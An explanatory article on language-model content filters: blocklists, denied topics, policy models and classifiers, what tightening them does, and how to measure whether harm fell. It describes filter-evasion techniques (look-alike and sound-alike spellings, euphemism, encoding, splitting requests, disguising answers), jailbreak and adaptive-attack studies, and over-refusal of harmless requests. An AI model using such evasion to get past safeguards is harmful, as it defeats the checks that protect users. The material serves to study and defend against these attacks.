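# How evasion of language-model content filters responds to tightening blocklists

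## What is a content filter, and what does it mean to tighten one?

A content filter is software outside a language model that checks the requests people send to the model or the answers it produces, and blocks some of them. Companies that offer chatbots to the public use filters against sexual material, hate speech, encouragement of self-harm and help with weapons or hacking. A business may also use one to keep its competitors' names out of the conversation. When harmful output gets through, companies often tighten the filter, which means changing it to block more. They may add words to a list, ban another topic or write a more detailed rule.

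People whose requests are blocked can reword them. If the new wording passes the filter and still means the same thing, they have evaded the filter, so a company may tighten its filter and still get as much harmful output as before. Whether that happens depends a good deal on what kind of prohibition the filter applies and at which point it applies it.

### The path of one message

A shop might build an assistant on Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out language models. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Bedrock checks the customer's request against all the rules the shop has configured, in parallel. If the request triggers any rule, Bedrock discards any answer from the model and sends the customer a stock message that the shop wrote in advance. Otherwise, Bedrock checks the model's answer and may replace it with the stock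 message. If the answer passes, the customer receives it unchanged.

The model sits between the two checks, and developers train models to refuse harmful requests on their own. These trained refusals are not part of the filter. Either safeguard can stop a request that the other misses, so it makes sense to test them separately. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, cover the model alone, without the classifiers that OpenAI adds in production. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write this arrangement as Filter(LLM(Filter(*P*))), where *P* is the prompt. A harmful request succeeds only if it passes the input filter, the model gives a harmful answer, and that answer passes the output filter.

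Real systems often have more parts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a small, fast classifier that checks whether a message touches on biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, matches the answer against a list of threat types and blocks it if the risk is high. In the two larger models of the family, further classifiers monitor the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing) and can pause an answer partway through until another check has run. Microsoft's Foundry service offers two extra checks for agents (models that act through other software), one on what the agent sends to a tool and one on what the tool sends back.

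Checking both the request and the answer catches more than checking only one, though the gain can be small. On a set of difficult test cases, OpenAI's system flagged 74.9% of the harmful cybersecurity cases at the request, 79.8% at the answer and 80.6% overall. If "overall" means flagged at either point, the two checks mostly missed the same cases, since independent misses would have put the overall figure at about 95%. The second check added more in biology, where the system flagged 87.7% at the request, 89.7% at the answer and 94.8% overall.

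### Four forms of prohibition

The simplest form is a blocklist, a list of words, phrases or text patterns that the filter looks for in a message. Microsoft lets customers of its Azure cloud put up to 10,000 terms in one list. Each term is either an exact string or a regular expression, a pattern that can match many strings. Customers can keep separate lists for requests and answers, and a new term takes effect in about five minutes. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a narrower equivalent in Bedrock, which matches only exact words or phrases of up to three words, with the same 10,000-entry limit. AWS also supplies a ready-made profanity list, which it keeps updated. Blocklists are an old technology that leading labs still use. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) mentions lists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity,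 among the tools for detecting child sexual abuse material.

A bank that doesn't want its assistant to give investment advice can't list every way of asking for it, but it can define a denied topic. According to AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, a Bedrock customer can set up to 30 topics, each with a name, a definition of at most 200 characters and, optionally, up to five sample phrases, such as "Should I invest in gold?" The service then uses context to determine whether a message belongs to the topic, so the exact words matter much less. AWS warns against using topics to catch single words or names, and against including exceptions in definitions. A definition that short and without exceptions can't easily separate recommending a bond from explaining what a bond is.

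A written policy has that room, because it describes in ordinary language what is allowed and what isn't, at whatever length the author needs. A language model then applies it to each message. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two downloadable models that take a policy and a message together and return a verdict with their reasoning. A gaming forum could give such a model its rules on discussing cheats, and a review site could give it rules on fake reviews. Neither would have to train a model.

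The fourth form is a trained classifier. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe, and the classifier learns to tell them apart. As OpenAI points out, it infers the boundary between safe and unsafe from the examples, without being given the policy that the labellers followed. Microsoft's standard filters are of this type and sort text into four categories (hate, sexual, violence, self-harm) at four levels of severity.

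Written policies are much easier to change than trained classifiers, but they haven't replaced them. According to OpenAI, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still judge better than a model reasoning from a written policy, and it is faster and uses less computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all the computing power used. GPT-5.6 therefore uses a classifier to choose which messages go to the model that reasons from the policy. Developers can also combine the two forms by using a written policy to generate a classifier's training examples.

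### What tightening changes

Tightening a blocklist means adding an entry. The filter then blocks everything it blocked before, plus any message that contains the new string. Tightening a list of denied topics means adding a topic, broadening a definition or adding sample phrases. Tightening a written policy means editing its text, which OpenAI says it can do on a live product faster than it could retrain a classifier.

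The company can tighten a classifier in two ways. It can retrain the classifier on examples of what the filter missed, which shifts the whole boundary between allowed and blocked content and may even let through things that the old version caught. Or it can leave the classifier alone and lower the threshold, the score at which the filter blocks. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes settings that work the second way. At low strength, Bedrock blocks only content that it classifies as harmful with high confidence. Medium strength adds the medium-confidence cases, and high strength adds the low-confidence ones.

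Azure's scale runs the other way because it grades how severe the content is, and the customer picks the severity at which blocking starts, so "low" is the strictest setting. Microsoft's default for text is medium. A table in Microsoft's documentation labels the low setting "least restrictive", although according to the description beside it, that setting flags the most content.

Some tightening happens without any action by the customer. AWS automatically applies periodic updates to the models behind its filters to deal with new kinds of attack. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025), AWS promised that a new tier would better detect variations in wording. A change like that aims to enforce the existing prohibitions better rather than add to the list.

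Two numbers describe what any of these changes does to a given set of messages:

- recall = harmful messages blocked ÷ all harmful messages
- false positive rate = harmless messages blocked ÷ all harmless messages

Lowering a filter's threshold or adding entries to its blocklist can only add to what it blocks. On a fixed set of messages, neither recall nor the false positive rate can fall as a result, and in practice both tend to rise. Only retraining the filter or rewriting its policy more precisely might raise recall while lowering the false positive rate.

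Xin and colleagues measured both numbers for six filters, all from 2025 or earlier, on 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones about the same topics. None of the requests were disguised.

| Filter | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| InjecGuard | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| GradSafe | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| o3 (an OpenAI reasoning model) | 0.99 | 0.14 |
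| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Prompt Guard has perfect recall because it blocked every request, which is why recall on its own is close to meaningless. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests on sensitive topics, of which 1,000 are harmful. At these rates, Llama Guard would catch 960 of the harmful requests but also block 5,940 harmless ones, while o3 would catch 990 and block 13,860 harmless ones. Using o3 would therefore stop 30 more harmful requests and wrongly block almost 8,000 more harmless ones. The number of extra wrongful blocks would be lower on everyday traffic, since the harmless requests in this test closely resembled the harmful ones.

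### The Scunthorpe problem

In April 1996, the profanity filter of AOL, then a large American internet provider, stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Engineers have called this kind of over-blocking the Scunthorpe problem ever since.

Matching only whole words would have prevented the Scunthorpe error, but it would not have helped the Manchester man who found in 2006 that his emails to the council about a planning application had been blocked because he used the word "erection" to refer to a structure. A list of strings cannot distinguish between the senses of a word. An allowlist of known exceptions helps only after somebody has complained. Haste makes these problems worse. In February 2018, Google's shopping search showed weapons that company policy prohibited. Google rushed out a fix that stopped shoppers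 from searching for glue guns or Burgundy wine.

Trained classifiers have reduced the problem but not ended it. In tests by Xin and colleagues, filters blocked harmless requests, including one for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved over recent decades and one for a poem about the Holocaust and the Nazi party. Certain words still strongly influence the result, even in models that can process the whole sentence. Companies sometimes knowingly accept that harmless users will be affected. OpenAI reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on its largest GPT-5.6 model block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and acknowledges that they create friction for harmless users. The tenfold figure doesn't measure how many of the people blocked meant any harm.

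### Jailbreaks, red-teaming and attack success

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. Jailbreaking and filter evasion overlap but differ. The model may still refuse a reworded request that passes the filter, and a prompt that overcomes the model's refusal may be so odd that any filter catches it. A universal jailbreak works for most or all of the banned questions in a domain, so an attacker needs to find it only once. Red-teaming is the authorised search for such weaknesses by employees, outside specialists or automated programs.

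The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under a study's stated criterion. The rate depends heavily on that criterion. Xin and colleagues tested a small open model, Mistral-7B, with an attack called TAP, in which a second language model searches for a wording that succeeds. The attack succeeded 98% of the time against the bare model. With Llama Guard checking both request and answer, only 8% of the attempts went undetected. A success rate for the bare model can therefore badly overstate the danger of a product with filters. But the 8% overstates the filter's protection, because TAP's search is aimed at the model's refusals and not at getting past a filter.

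OpenAI used a harder criterion for GPT-5.6. It took the best universal jailbreak that its automated red-teaming had found and measured how many tasks an attacker could complete with it in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The rate was 83.0% with blocking switched off, almost exactly what the model scores without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak did not noticeably reduce the model's ability. The rate fell to 10.0% with the safeguards on and to zero after OpenAI added further mitigations, but that zero applies only to this one jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested the same safeguards, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours.

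### What can follow a block

Tightening a filter can have four results. The first is that the filter catches a request it used to pass, which is the only result that a test on a fixed set of messages can measure. The other three depend on what the person does next. Some people give up, which is called deterrence. Others reword the request until it passes, or take it to another service with a looser filter or none, and both are called displacement. A determined user can go through several of these results in an evening.

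Product design influences what people do after a filter blocks them. When an Azure filter blocks a request, Microsoft sends the developer's program an error message that includes the sentence "Please modify your prompt and retry." This advice is equally useful to people with harmless questions and people with harmful ones. OpenAI gives ChatGPT users who are blocked on GPT-5.6 an easy way to retry on a less capable model, so they can switch models without leaving the company's product.

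A company that counts only its own model's harmful output would count it as a success when a user leaves for a rival, regardless of what the rival's model then writes. The company also can't easily tell from its records which users left and which gave up, because both stop sending requests. Users who got past the filter by rewording are even harder to find, because the filter classified their requests as harmless.

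## Why can a request be reworded past a longer blocklist?

Rewording works because a blocklist and a language model process the same message differently. A blocklist compares characters, so if it contains "sandwich", a message with "sandwhich" passes. The model behind the filter has learned from vast amounts of human writing, including typos, and will almost certainly answer as if the word were spelled correctly.

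Models have been able to read misspelled text for years. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites earlier tests in which GPT-4, released in 2023, came close to human readers at coping with misspellings. But heavy garbling makes models less accurate. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that scores fell when typing errors were added to test questions. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, even the mostly English-language OLMo models lost less than ten percentage points at the highest level of noise. On school maths problems, Alibaba's Qwen models fell from about 40% correct to about 27% at 70% noise. Newer models probably lose less. Still, someone who garbles a request for difficult technical help may get it past the filter and receive a worse answer.

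### One word, 65,536 spellings

Suppose a company wants to ban the word "sandwich", and each of its eight letters has three look-alikes, such as a digit, an accented letter or a letter from another alphabet. Each position can then hold any of four characters, so the number of possible spellings is

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 4^8 = 65,536

Microsoft and AWS both limit a blocklist to 10,000 entries, too few to hold a sixth of the disguised spellings. If a company added an entry each time a disguised spelling turned up, more than 98% of the spellings would still be unblocked after the first thousand additions.

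One blocklist entry can catch all 65,536 spellings of "sandwich" if the filter replaces every look-alike with its plain letter before comparing anything, a step engineers call normalisation. A regular expression that accepts any of four characters at each position does the same job. The large number of spellings is therefore a good argument against adding them one at a time, but not against blocklists in general.

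Normalisation is difficult when a character resembles more than one letter. The digit 1, for example, can stand for an "i" or an "l". People can also put punctuation or spaces between letters, so the filter has to ignore those too, but then it finds banned words that run across two harmless ones. A gaming forum that bans "cheat" and ignores spaces will block "we each eat lunch at noon".

The evader is also constrained, because the model must still recognise the word. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes a search for look-alike characters that people can read and chatbots can't. Most popular models could still read many of the substitutions, but some characters, including one version of the digit 7, were unreadable to most of them. Such characters are useless for getting an answer past a filter, so fewer spellings would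 work than the number of possible substitutions suggests.

Normalisation can't catch a change of words. "Two slices of bread with cheese between them" describes a sandwich without using the word. The company could ban "bread", but that would also block questions about baking bread. A group of friends could also agree to call a sandwich an "envelope" and explain the code to the model. Banning "envelope" would stop them only until they picked another word, and it would block people asking about the post. A better blocklist can catch more altered spellings with few extra false positives, but each entry added to catch altered vocabulary is likely to block many harmless messages for a small gain.

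### Kinds of evasion

Altered spelling is the oldest kind of rewording. Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2023), in *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks*, wrote a program that disguises words as social media users do, by swapping letters for look-alikes, inserting punctuation and reversing the order of syllables. They trained a model to spot the results in five European languages. It reached an F1 score of 0.88, where 1 would mean that it found every disguised word and flagged nothing else. Altered spelling defeats a blocklist that doesn't normalise text, and it can also defeat a classifier trained only on properly spelled examples.

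Mapping look-alike letters back to plain ones doesn't help with sound-alikes, because the substitute may be a correctly spelled word. An English speaker could get around a ban on "flower" by writing "flour". Chinese offers far more room for this, since many characters share a pronunciation. To catch these substitutes, a filter needs information about how words sound. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) describes a method that traces Chinese sound-alikes back to entries on a list of toxic words, without training a new model. Its main results exclude emoji that stand in for words, which the paper lists as a limitation.

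An obvious remedy is to use a language model as the filter, so that the filter can recover the meaning of a reworded request as well as the model it protects. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*. They took 2,533 toxic Chinese sentences and disguised each in eight ways, based on the shape, sound or meaning of the characters. They changed less than 30% of the characters on average and removed the sentences that people found hard to read, which left 20,087. They then tested whether nine American and Chinese models could identify the toxic sentences. Even the strongest missed certain kinds of disguise, and the Chinese models had no clear advantage over the American ones.

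The researchers tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's detection by training it on just ten disguised examples. Its recall on two kinds of disguise rose from under 60% to over 98%, but the share of harmless messages it wrongly flagged rose from 2% to more than 30%. Native speakers who checked its work concluded that it still didn't recover the meaning of the disguised text. It had apparently learned to flag anything that looked odd. These models date from 2025 or earlier and current ones should do better, but a gap remains whenever a filter recovers less of a message's meaning than the model it protects. Companies have a continuing reason to use smaller models as filters, because they are cheaper.

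Euphemism replaces a banned word with an indirect or coded one, which defeats a blocklist even after normalisation. Denied topics, written policies and trained classifiers are more likely to catch it because they can take the rest of the message into account. They are weakest when the expression is new and the surrounding sentence gives no clue to its meaning.

Encoding converts the whole request into another notation. *Broken-Token* (2025) lists common examples, including binary, simple letter-shift ciphers and text written backwards. Encoding defeats a blocklist, as well as any classifier or policy model that can't decode a message the main model can. But language models break text into tokens, which are often whole words in ordinary prose and much shorter fragments in scrambled text, so encoded requests are conspicuous. *Broken-Token* proposes a filter that counts the characters per token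 without decoding anything. A euphemism made of ordinary words would pass that check.

Splitting a request across several messages can defeat all four forms of prohibition if the filter checks each message alone, because no single message contains the banned phrase or reveals the purpose. Checking the whole conversation remedies this, but takes more computing power as the conversation grows.

The last kind disguises the model's answer. A user can ask the model to avoid or misspell certain words in its reply, so that an output blocklist has nothing to match. A classifier or written policy that judges the whole answer is harder to evade this way, though Yang and colleagues' results suggest that it can still be evaded.

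### Five Chinese chatbots

The most thorough test of these ideas on live products comes from China, where political censorship gives companies a strong reason to filter. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (NDSS security conference, February 2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied five chatbots: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. Much of what these filters block is ordinary political information, so evading them doesn't do the harm that evading a filter on dangerous content can, but the mechanics are the same.

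The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 sensitive questions, with versions of each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, for 240 queries. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, they sent every query to every service five times, using a new chat each time, for a total of about 6,000 tests. They also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the company's server to see when a block occurred and what the server had already sent, and to distinguish the filter's blocks from refusals the model wrote.

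Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 queries at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. All five services blocked some requests on arrival and some answers while or after writing them. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi could also stop after a web search, before starting the answer.

Request blocking was extremely consistent. Qwen, for instance, blocked 33 queries on arrival and did so in all five runs, which makes 165 blocks. DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao were just as regular. Answer blocking was erratic: of 349 queries that ran into it, only 29 did so in every run. (There were only 240 queries, so the count must include the same query more than once, presumably for different services.)

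The same kind of filter could block a request consistently but block answers to it only some of the time. A repeated request is the same string every time, but the model words its answer differently on each run and may not include a sensitive name. Blocking became regular when the name was nearly unavoidable. DeepSeek blocked its own answer to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four out of five runs in each language, since an answer naturally includes the name Xi Jinping.

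Blocks on answers also came late. DeepSeek and Qwen had often sent almost the whole answer to the user's computer before an error message replaced it on the screen. DeepSeek was still doing this twenty months later, in the one-night test on 17 November 2026 described in AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026). The chatbot was summarising what it had found about the deletion of feminist posts in China when everything it had written vanished and a one-line refusal replaced it.

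#### Evidence for keyword matching

The researchers couldn't inspect the filters' code, so they tested them from outside, using the 41 distinct queries that the services had blocked on arrival or, in Baidu-Chat's case, just before the search. Software picked out the names in each query, and the experts supplied likely terms for the 27% of queries in which it found none. The researchers then sent the terms alone, in every combination. Each of the 41 queries contained at least one combination that triggered the filter without the rest of the question.

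That is strong evidence for keyword matching, though a trained classifier can also react to a bare word, as Xin and colleagues found with Western filters. The comparison between languages strengthens the case. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked exactly the same questions on arrival in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. Qwen also refused two English questions about disputed sovereignty that it usually answered in full in Chinese. Separate word lists for each language could easily produce these differences, whereas a filter that judged the subject of a question would be unlikely to.

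The lists do include some coded language. Four of the services blocked a Chinese question about a made-up date that internet users write in place of 4 June 1989, the day of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Someone had evidently noticed the code and added it, which can happen only after a euphemism has become well known.

#### Getting past the filters

To evade the request filters, the researchers misspelled triggering words in English and replaced them with sound-alikes in Chinese. They tried different versions until one worked, then put it into the original question. For the answer filters, the experts predicted which sensitive words a reply would contain, and the researchers asked the model to use substitutes. Where that wasn't possible, they asked it to misspell every word.

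Evasion succeeded for all 41 request-blocked queries and all 197 distinct answer-blocked queries, and the models gave relevant answers. About 36% of the final queries in the answer tests contained a term that the request filter also blocked, which suggests that the request and answer filters share some entries.

The 100% success rate comes from an adaptive test, in which the evaders saw the filter's decision after each attempt and revised the wording. They had expert help and no fixed limit on the number of tries. The result shows that every blocked query could be reworded to pass the filter. It doesn't show how quickly an ordinary user would find such a wording, or how many users would keep trying. The test also didn't cover splitting a request across messages, because every query had its own chat.

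The figures are from March 2025, and the services have changed since. Ablove and colleagues note in their conference slides that Baidu-Chat began hosting two DeepSeek models and that Alibaba opened Qwen to the general public after first offering it only through a console for businesses. The same rewordings may no longer work, and the same questions may no longer trigger a block.

### Why the lists persist

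Word lists are easy to evade, but large technology companies still rely on them, partly because a trained refusal is less predictable. *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Yu's analysis from early 2024, describes Chinese censorship as two layers, with a keyword filter on requests and answers as extra security on top of the model's training. Ablove and colleagues found that when a model, rather than a filter, refused a question, it did so in only three runs out of five on average. Asked in Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang had lost his post, Qwen described a routine rotation of officials once and reported the dismissal four times. A company that answers to a censor will probably prefer a filter that gives the same result every time, even if a misspelling defeats it.

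The other reason is regulation. Companies registering a chatbot with the Chinese authorities must follow *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), written by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. They have to use "keywords, classification models and other means" to check what users type, and maintain a keyword library that covers 17 risks, eight political or criminal and nine forms of discrimination.

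The document recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. It recommends 200 keywords for each of the first eight risks and 100 for each of the other nine, and a company can choose how to allocate the remaining 7,500. The document uses "shall" for having a comprehensive library but "should" for these numbers, and under TC260's rules a company that misses a "should" can still pass its safety assessment.

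A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025, and Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and DeepSeek helped to draft it. Its main text still requires providers to check user input with keywords and classifiers. The 10,000 keywords and the weekly updates are now in an appendix "for reference", under preparations for a safety assessment, so they don't strictly determine the size of the filter that runs on live traffic. The new standard gives word lists a larger role where a model runs on the user's own device. There, the provider must check the model's answers with technology such as a keyword library, and must update that library regularly when the device is online.

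CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated both documents, wrote in December 2025 that it was unclear to what extent Chinese firms would follow the standards while rushing to develop new models. Ablove and colleagues did not show that any of the five companies had built its list to satisfy TC260. Still, a word list suits an inspector because anyone can check its length and when it was last updated, though it is much harder to check what share of disguised requests it catches.

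Both documents also tell companies to act against persistent offenders. The 2024 version calls for measures such as suspension after three prohibited inputs in a row or five in a day, while the 2025 standard lets each company set and announce its own number. Such a limit could reduce evasion more than adding another thousand keywords, because it gives people fewer tries at finding a wording that works. But only attempts that the filter recognises count towards the limit, and the weekly update can't include a phrase that nobody at the company has noticed.

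## How can one tell whether a filter change reduced harm?

A company that tightens its filter knows within a day how many messages the new version blocks, but not how much harmful help people still get from the model. A short formula shows what the company would have to find out:

H = A(1 − r)cu

H is the harmful output of one service over some period, such as a month. A is the number of harmful attempts people make, and r is the filter's recall, so A(1 − r) is the number of attempts that get past it. The model refuses some of those on its own, and c is the share it answers. Some answers are wrong or too vague to use, so u is the average usefulness of all the answers, where 1 means as useful as the same model's answers without any safeguards.

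Suppose people make 10,000 attempts and the filter catches 60% of them. If the model answers half of the rest, and those answers are 80% as useful as unguarded ones, then

H = 10,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1,600

or as much harmful help as 1,600 fully useful answers. The formula adds up answers as if they all did the same damage, so it makes sense to calculate H separately for, say, hate speech and help with weapons.

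Tightening can change all four terms. A falls when people give up or go elsewhere, but it can also rise, because a blocked user who rewrites a request five times makes six attempts instead of one. Recall usually rises on the wordings people used before the change, and falls if they switch to wordings the filter doesn't recognise. Disguising a request can lower u, as heavy misspelling does.

The share of passed attempts that the model answers, c, can change even if the model and users' behavior stay the same. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 attempts pass the filter, and the model refuses 3,000 of them and answers 1,000. A new rule then catches 2,000 attempts that the model would have refused anyway. People still get 1,000 harmful answers, even though recall rises from 60% to 80%, because c rises from 25% to 50%.

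### One count of flags, two opposite results

Suppose the filter flags 6,000 of 10,000 harmful attempts in the month before its blocklist is tightened and 4,500 in the month after. At least two very different explanations are consistent with those counts.

| | Harmful attempts | Recall | Flagged | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| After, if many people stopped trying | 5,000 | 90% | 4,500 | 500 |
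| After, if people reworded | 10,000 | 45% | 4,500 | 5,500 |

The company sees flags fall by a quarter in both cases, but the number of attempts that get through drops by 88% in one and rises by 38% in the other. Social media companies ran into the same problem years ago. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems found over 97% before any user complained, but added that this rate didn't show what the systems had missed.

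Even the better case may not reduce harm overall, because H covers a single service and leaves out requests that move to a rival. If the 5,000 missing attempts all went to a service with no filter, 5,500 attempts would get through across the two services, the same number as if everyone had stayed and reworded. Weaker safeguards are not hard to find. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold.

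### Most flags can be wrong

The table leaves out harmless messages, which on a large service vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose the same service also receives 10 million harmless messages a month, and the filter's false positive rate is 0.1%. It then wrongly blocks 10,000 of them. Together with the 4,500 harmful attempts it catches after the tightening, that makes 14,500 flags, of which

4,500 ÷ 14,500 ≈ 31%

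are right. The filter passes 99.9% of harmless messages, yet more than two thirds of the messages it blocks are harmless. The cause is the low base rate, meaning that harmful messages make up only about one in a thousand.

False positives also obscure the trend in total flags. Before the tightening, the service had 16,000 flags, of which 10,000 were false positives. The filter now catches 25% fewer harmful attempts, but the total falls by only 9%. If the tightening also raised the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.115%, the filter would wrongly block another 1,500 messages and the total wouldn't change.

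A company can estimate how many flagged messages truly broke the rules by having people check a random sample of them. Meta's *Precision metric* divides this estimate by the number of items the company acted on. But in the example, precision after the change is 31% whether people gave up or reworded their messages. Checking flagged messages can't distinguish the two cases, because they differ only in what the filter let through.

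### Seven ways to measure a change

Companies and researchers can use several methods, which differ in which terms of H they can measure and in whether anyone has a chance to respond to the new filter.

| Method | What it measures | Who can respond to the new filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | r, c and the false positive rate on chosen messages | Nobody |
| Adaptive test | r and c against someone trying to get through | Testers |
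| Labelled sample of unflagged traffic | Attempts that got through, A(1 − r) | Users |
| Silent trial | What the new filter would flag in current traffic | Nobody |
| Staggered rollout | The change's effect on whatever the company measures in both groups | Users |
| Red-team hours | The effort needed to get through | Testers |
| Usefulness rubric | u | Depends on where the answers come from |

### Fixed test sets

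A fixed test set is a collection of messages with known labels. The company runs the old and new filters on it and compares their recall and false positive rates. The company can do this before launch and repeat it at little expense. The set should contain more than the wordings that prompted the update, which is why *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) also tested unseen variants and harmless chats.

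The result depends largely on which messages are tested. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic. This is a sensible way to check whether a known weakness has been fixed. But if a test set contains only messages the old filter missed, the old filter's recall on it is zero by construction. Almost any new filter will look better on that set, even one that misses messages the old filter caught.

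Test sets also become outdated. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. It trained a detector on the first month's data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks the detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The study assumed that attackers were not adapting to the detector, so the rise came from ordinary changes in which jailbreaks were popular. A company that kept testing on the first month's jailbreaks would not have seen this rise.

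Testing each request only once can make c look lower than it is for a person who keeps trying. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports tests of several small open models on 313 harmful queries. With one answer per query, all but one model gave harmful answers to less than 1.6% of the queries. That share rose steadily for every model with more answers per query. After 1,000 answers per query, a Llama model that had looked safer than a Qwen model looked worse.

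### Harmless requests that look harmful

Ordinary harmless messages are too easy to test a good filter, so researchers have built test sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They call wrongly refusing such requests over-refusal. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) traces how these sets have grown. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts, and its creators found that models often refused because of particular words. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts in ten categories. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) introduced a set of 450,000, generated separately for each model so that the prompts would be difficult for it.

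A low over-refusal score is meaningless on its own, because a model that answers everything gets a perfect one. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, therefore measured both how often 21 open models refused harmless prompts and how often they answered harmful ones, without a separate filter. On OR-Bench, the share of harmless prompts refused ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% and had almost no correlation with the share of harmful prompts answered (−0.03). The most restrictive model, Airavata, still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of harmful prompts, while Qwen-2.5-7B made each kind of error less than 1% of the time. These are mostly small models from 2025 or earlier, but the results are a good reason to doubt that a company has reduced harm just because its product now refuses more.

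Over-refusal benchmarks don't directly show how often a filter will wrongly block requests on a live service. *PGuard* (2026) reports both measures for a family of filters. On XSTest and OR-Bench, the different versions wrongly blocked between 6.12% and 15.35% of requests on average. On real harmless text traffic, they blocked between 3.69% and 5.05%. The gap between the best and worst versions was much smaller on real traffic, so someone comparing them by benchmark score alone would overestimate how much the choice matters to users. Even the lowest traffic rate would mean 369,000 wrong blocks in 10 million harmless messages.

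An average can also hide which users are most affected. Tightening a filter may barely change the overall false positive rate and still make a product close to useless for a defence lawyer. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that small models refused more harmless requests when the prompt placed them in a legal setting. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people.

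### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test, like the one on the five Chinese chatbots, captures some of the rewording that a fixed set of prompts misses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority of them.

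Two adaptive tests are harder to compare than two fixed ones, because the result depends on how hard the testers tried. If each try has an independent 2% chance of success, ten tries succeed at least once 18% of the time and a hundred tries 87% of the time. A company that gave its testers ten tries before the change and a hundred after it would conclude that the new filter was far worse, even if the two filters were identical. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) recommends defining the quantity an attack success rate is meant to estimate before comparing two such rates, and checking that an answer to each test prompt would count as harmful under the study's own definition.

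To estimate H from an adaptive test, the company would also need to know how many of its users try as hard as the testers, which no laboratory test can measure.

### Reading what the filter let through

The two cases in the worked example differ in their unflagged traffic, so the direct way to tell them apart is to have people or a stronger model label a random sample of those messages. Meta applies this idea to Facebook and Instagram in its *Prevalence metric*, a sample-based estimate of the percentage of all views that go to content that breaks its rules.

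With 10 million messages, a random sample of 100,000 unflagged ones would contain about 40 harmful attempts before the tightening. Afterwards it would contain about 5 if people had stopped trying and about 55 if they had reworded their attempts. The fall to 5 would be clear from a sample of this size, but the rise to 55 could be due to chance. To distinguish that rise from chance with confidence, the company would need to label roughly 170,000 messages from each month.

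When harmful messages are this rare, labelling errors cause more trouble than sampling errors. A labeller who wrongly marks one harmless message in a thousand as harmful will produce about 100 false alarms in the sample, far more than the true count of 5. A second, more careful look at everything marked harmful removes most of these false alarms and takes little work, since it covers perhaps 150 messages. Missed harm is harder to correct. A labeller who doesn't know that a group of users calls a sandwich an "envelope" will pass the same messages the filter passed, so labellers should read the model's answer as well as the request.

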